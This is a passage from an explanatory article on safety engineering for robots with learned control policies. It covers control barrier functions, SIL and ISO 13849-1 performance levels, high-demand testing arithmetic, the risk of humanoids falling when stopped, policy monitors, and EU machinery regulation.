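Here $u$ is the command, and $h$, called a control barrier function, is a safety margin that must not become negative. The constraint lets the margin shrink, but more slowly as it approaches zero.

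Suppose $h$ is the distance from the gripper to a hand minus 15 cm, and $\alpha$ is 2 per second. If the gripper is 25 cm from a hand that isn't moving, $h$ is 0.1 m, so the gripper may approach at no more than 0.2 m per second. The filter reduces an approach command of 0.5 m per second to 0.2 m per second and leaves sideways motion unchanged. If the hand moves toward the gripper at 0.3 m per second, the gripper has to back away at 0.1 m per second or faster.

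The mathematical guarantee holds only for the positions the filter receives. The 7 cm error from the drifting encoder would use up almost half of the 15 cm margin, and the filter keeps no margin around a gloved hand that the camera system misses. A filter can also leave the arm stopped indefinitely behind a hand, or push it into a position unlike any in the policy's training data. Feng and colleagues call for run-time assurance together with hardware safeguards suited to the robot. This is sensible because a brake triggered by a scanner does not depend on the filter's estimate of where the hand is.

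### Performance levels and safety integrity levels

Standards grade safety functions by how rarely they fail dangerously. IEC 61508, the general standard for safety-related electronics, uses safety integrity levels (SIL) from 1 to 4. *Whitepaper on the topic of how to manage safety instrumented functions* (Lundteigen, Håbrekke and Lee, 2025) gives the failure band for each level. ISO 13849-1, the standard for machine controls, uses performance levels from a to e. Schneider Electric's *Performance Level (PL)* also defines these by dangerous failures per hour.

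| Integrity level | Low demand: failures per demand | High demand: dangerous failures per hour | Performance level |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | None |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | e |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | d |
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | c up to 3 × 10⁻⁶, b above that |
| None | – | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | a |

To reach a level, designers must achieve a low failure rate and also limit common-cause failures, follow a controlled process for writing software, and in some cases provide a second channel.

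### From one demand in four years to 175 a year

The hardware faults in the arm's fault tree cause a dangerous motion about once in four years. The learned policy, at 0.02 dangerous motions per hour, causes about 175 a year. IEC 61508 draws the line between low and high demand at one demand a year, so the policy moves the stop into high-demand operation. (People also walk into the scanner's zone while the arm is moving normally, and most designers would count those stops as demands too. The example leaves them out to isolate the effect of the policy.)

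A test protects the worker only if it finds a broken stop before the next dangerous motion. Let a part fail silently at a rate $\lambda$, with a test every $T$ hours and dangerous motions at a rate $D$. Averaging over the moments at which the part might fail gives

$$\text{strike rate} = \lambda\left[1 - \frac{1-e^{-DT}}{DT}\right]$$

If dangerous motions are rare, the accident rate is close to $D \times \lambda T/2$, the demand rate times the probability of failure on demand. If they are frequent, it approaches the stop's failure rate, $\lambda$, because almost every failure leads to an accident before the next test. High-demand bands therefore use the failure rate per hour.

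The difference changes the grade of the warehouse stop, even though the hardware is the same. Its probability of failure on demand was $2.01\times10^{-4}$, which is in the band for SIL 3. Its failure rate per hour is $2.7\times10^{-5}$, which is too high even for SIL 1. This rate is the sum of $2.5\times10^{-5}$ for the brake and $2\times10^{-6}$ for shared scanner failures. The probability of failure on demand is low because a brake test every eight hours finds most failures long before a rare drive fault occurs.

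The formula gives a strike rate of about $3\times10^{-6}$ per hour with the policy running, since the brake test still usually comes before the next dangerous motion. Standards limit how far a designer can rely on that timing. DGUV's *Fourth edition of EN ISO 13849-1* (2023), a guide from Germany's accident insurers, explains that a single channel with automatic testing must be tested at least 100 times as often as demands occur, or the test must run at the moment of demand and still prevent the harm. A test every 333 hours would meet that ratio for hardware faults alone, but the arm would need one every 30 minutes with the policy running.

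Redundancy also matters more in high-demand operation. According to Lundteigen and colleagues, the process industry's version of the standard requires a SIL 2 function to tolerate one fault in high-demand mode, but not in low-demand mode. If the arm had a second brake and a tenth of brake failures affected both, the rate would fall to about $4.5\times10^{-6}$ per hour, enough for SIL 1. Automatic checks that caught 90% of the remaining failures in time would bring it to SIL 2.

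More frequent testing can damage the equipment. In an example from Lundteigen and colleagues, a valve that protects a gas flare system needs a test every 2,439 hours if it faces two demands a year, and every 244 hours if it faces 20. With a target ten times stricter, 20 demands a year would mean testing the valve almost daily, and the tests would wear it out. Lundteigen and colleagues recommend counting successful responses to demands as partial tests. The warehouse could do the same by recording the stopping distance each time someone walks into the zone.

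### When stopping does not make the robot safe

All of this depends on a stopped robot being harmless, but a humanoid that balances on two legs may fall over when its power is cut. The top of a rigid 1.7 m rod toppling from upright hits the floor at about 7 m per second. A humanoid's knees would probably buckle and slow the fall, but if a scanner cuts the power when someone comes close, the robot could still fall on that person.

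An owner could keep people further away than the robot is tall, but then the robot couldn't hand them anything. The robot could also crouch before the power goes off, or stand still with its motors on. Either response requires working motors, sensors and balance control throughout the stop. If the balance controller is a learned policy, the safety function depends on the kind of component it was supposed to guard against. This is the most serious problem for the conventional answer, because no simple mechanism can take over balancing.

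Safety standards for such robots are still in development. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, the planned ISO 25785-1, was a committee draft at its latest listed stage. It covers legged and wheeled robots that need active control to stay balanced, but only in workplaces closed to the public. In *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built*, Novanta, a company in the working group, gives a three-year timeline starting in July 2025, so publication would come around mid-2028. In China, the industry ministry is consulting until 9 December on plans for mandatory humanoid standards, including ones for mechanical and electrical safety, 周 and 张 (2026) report in *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求*.

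Stopping can also be the wrong response for a robot that stands securely. In the earlier case of a hand pinned against the shelf, the arm should back off a few centimetres. The European Union's regulation allows for this, since it requires that an emergency stop create no additional risks and trigger protective movements where necessary. However, a function that reverses the arm needs information about which direction is safe.

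Some harm involves no dangerous motion. A hospital robot can hand a patient the wrong medicine without breaking any speed, force or distance limit. A separate device could read the barcode on the package and keep the tray locked unless it matches the prescription, so a conventional safety function still works if someone can reduce the hazard to a simple check. Such a check is much harder to write for a home robot that gives a glass of water to someone who can't swallow safely. The industrial standard doesn't apply to these robots, since its scope, as given in ISO's *Robotics* (2025), excludes medical, healthcare and consumer robots.

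### Policy monitors as safety functions

A policy monitor that pauses the arm to protect a worker would fit the EU definition of a safety function. Developers rarely call their monitors safety functions because the monitors miss too many dangerous motions. A monitor that detects 80% of dangerous motions misses 35 of the 175 each year, or 0.004 per hour. That is 400 times the upper limit for SIL 1, not counting alarms that come too late.

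On these figures, the monitor could miss at most one dangerous motion in 2,000 and still meet the limit. Showing this with 95% confidence would require 6,000 independent dangerous motions without a miss, by the rule of three used earlier. Waiting for that many to occur would take 300,000 robot-hours, so engineers would have to stage them with dummy hands, in conditions that resemble real use, and repeat the tests after a relevant update.

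The monitor would also need a precise specification. According to DGUV, the specification that ISO 13849-1 requires for every safety function includes the triggering event, the reaction, the permitted response time and the expected demand rate. "A hand is within 15 cm of a gripper moving faster than 0.1 m per second" could be a trigger, but "the task is likely to fail" is too vague. The monitor would need sensors and a computer that do not fail when the policy's do, and it would have to respond safely to its own faults. The standard's software section has no specific requirements for artificial intelligence, so a developer would have to justify the training data and test results by other means.

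A hand detector with a narrow task is therefore a more realistic candidate than a general failure predictor. A general monitor is still useful without a safety rating. If it slowed the arm in time for 80% of dangerous motions, demands on the protective stop would fall from 175 to 35 a year. But it must not interrupt work too often. A worker who sees several pointless stops an hour has an obvious reason to bypass them, and ISO 13849-1 now requires designers to minimise the motivation to defeat safety functions.

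### Learned safety components in European law

The EU machinery regulation will apply from 20 January 2027, replacing a 2006 directive. Its strictest category includes safety components "with fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches" and machines that contain such systems. European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products*, a summary of the law, confirms that both need third-party assessment. The warehouse policy would not fall into this category merely because it is learned, as long as other mechanisms perform the safety functions.

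Intertek (2025), a certification company, points out that the regulation does not define "self-evolving", so it is unclear whether the term covers a learned hand detector whose network stops learning before delivery. Even if it doesn't, devices that detect people are on a separate list of products with their own assessment procedures. A manufacturer planning to sell such a detector next year would be wise to ask an assessor early which procedures apply.

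For control systems with self-evolving behaviour, the regulation requires that the machine stay within its defined task and movement space, that someone can correct it at all times, and that it can record data on safety-related decisions. It also forbids any machine from changing its own settings, even while learning, if the change could create a hazard. These rules follow the conventional approach, in which a learned system does not control the limits placed on it.

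A July 2026 amendment by the Council of the European Union and the European Parliament moved most rules for high-risk AI in machinery out of the AI Act and into the machinery regulation. The European Commission must now write the corresponding safety requirements, which are to apply by 2 August 2028. EUROGIP, a French occupational risk body, expects that manufacturers will in principle not need a separate assessment under the AI Act. Until the Commission publishes the requirements, companies have to design learned safety components without knowing every requirement they will have to meet.
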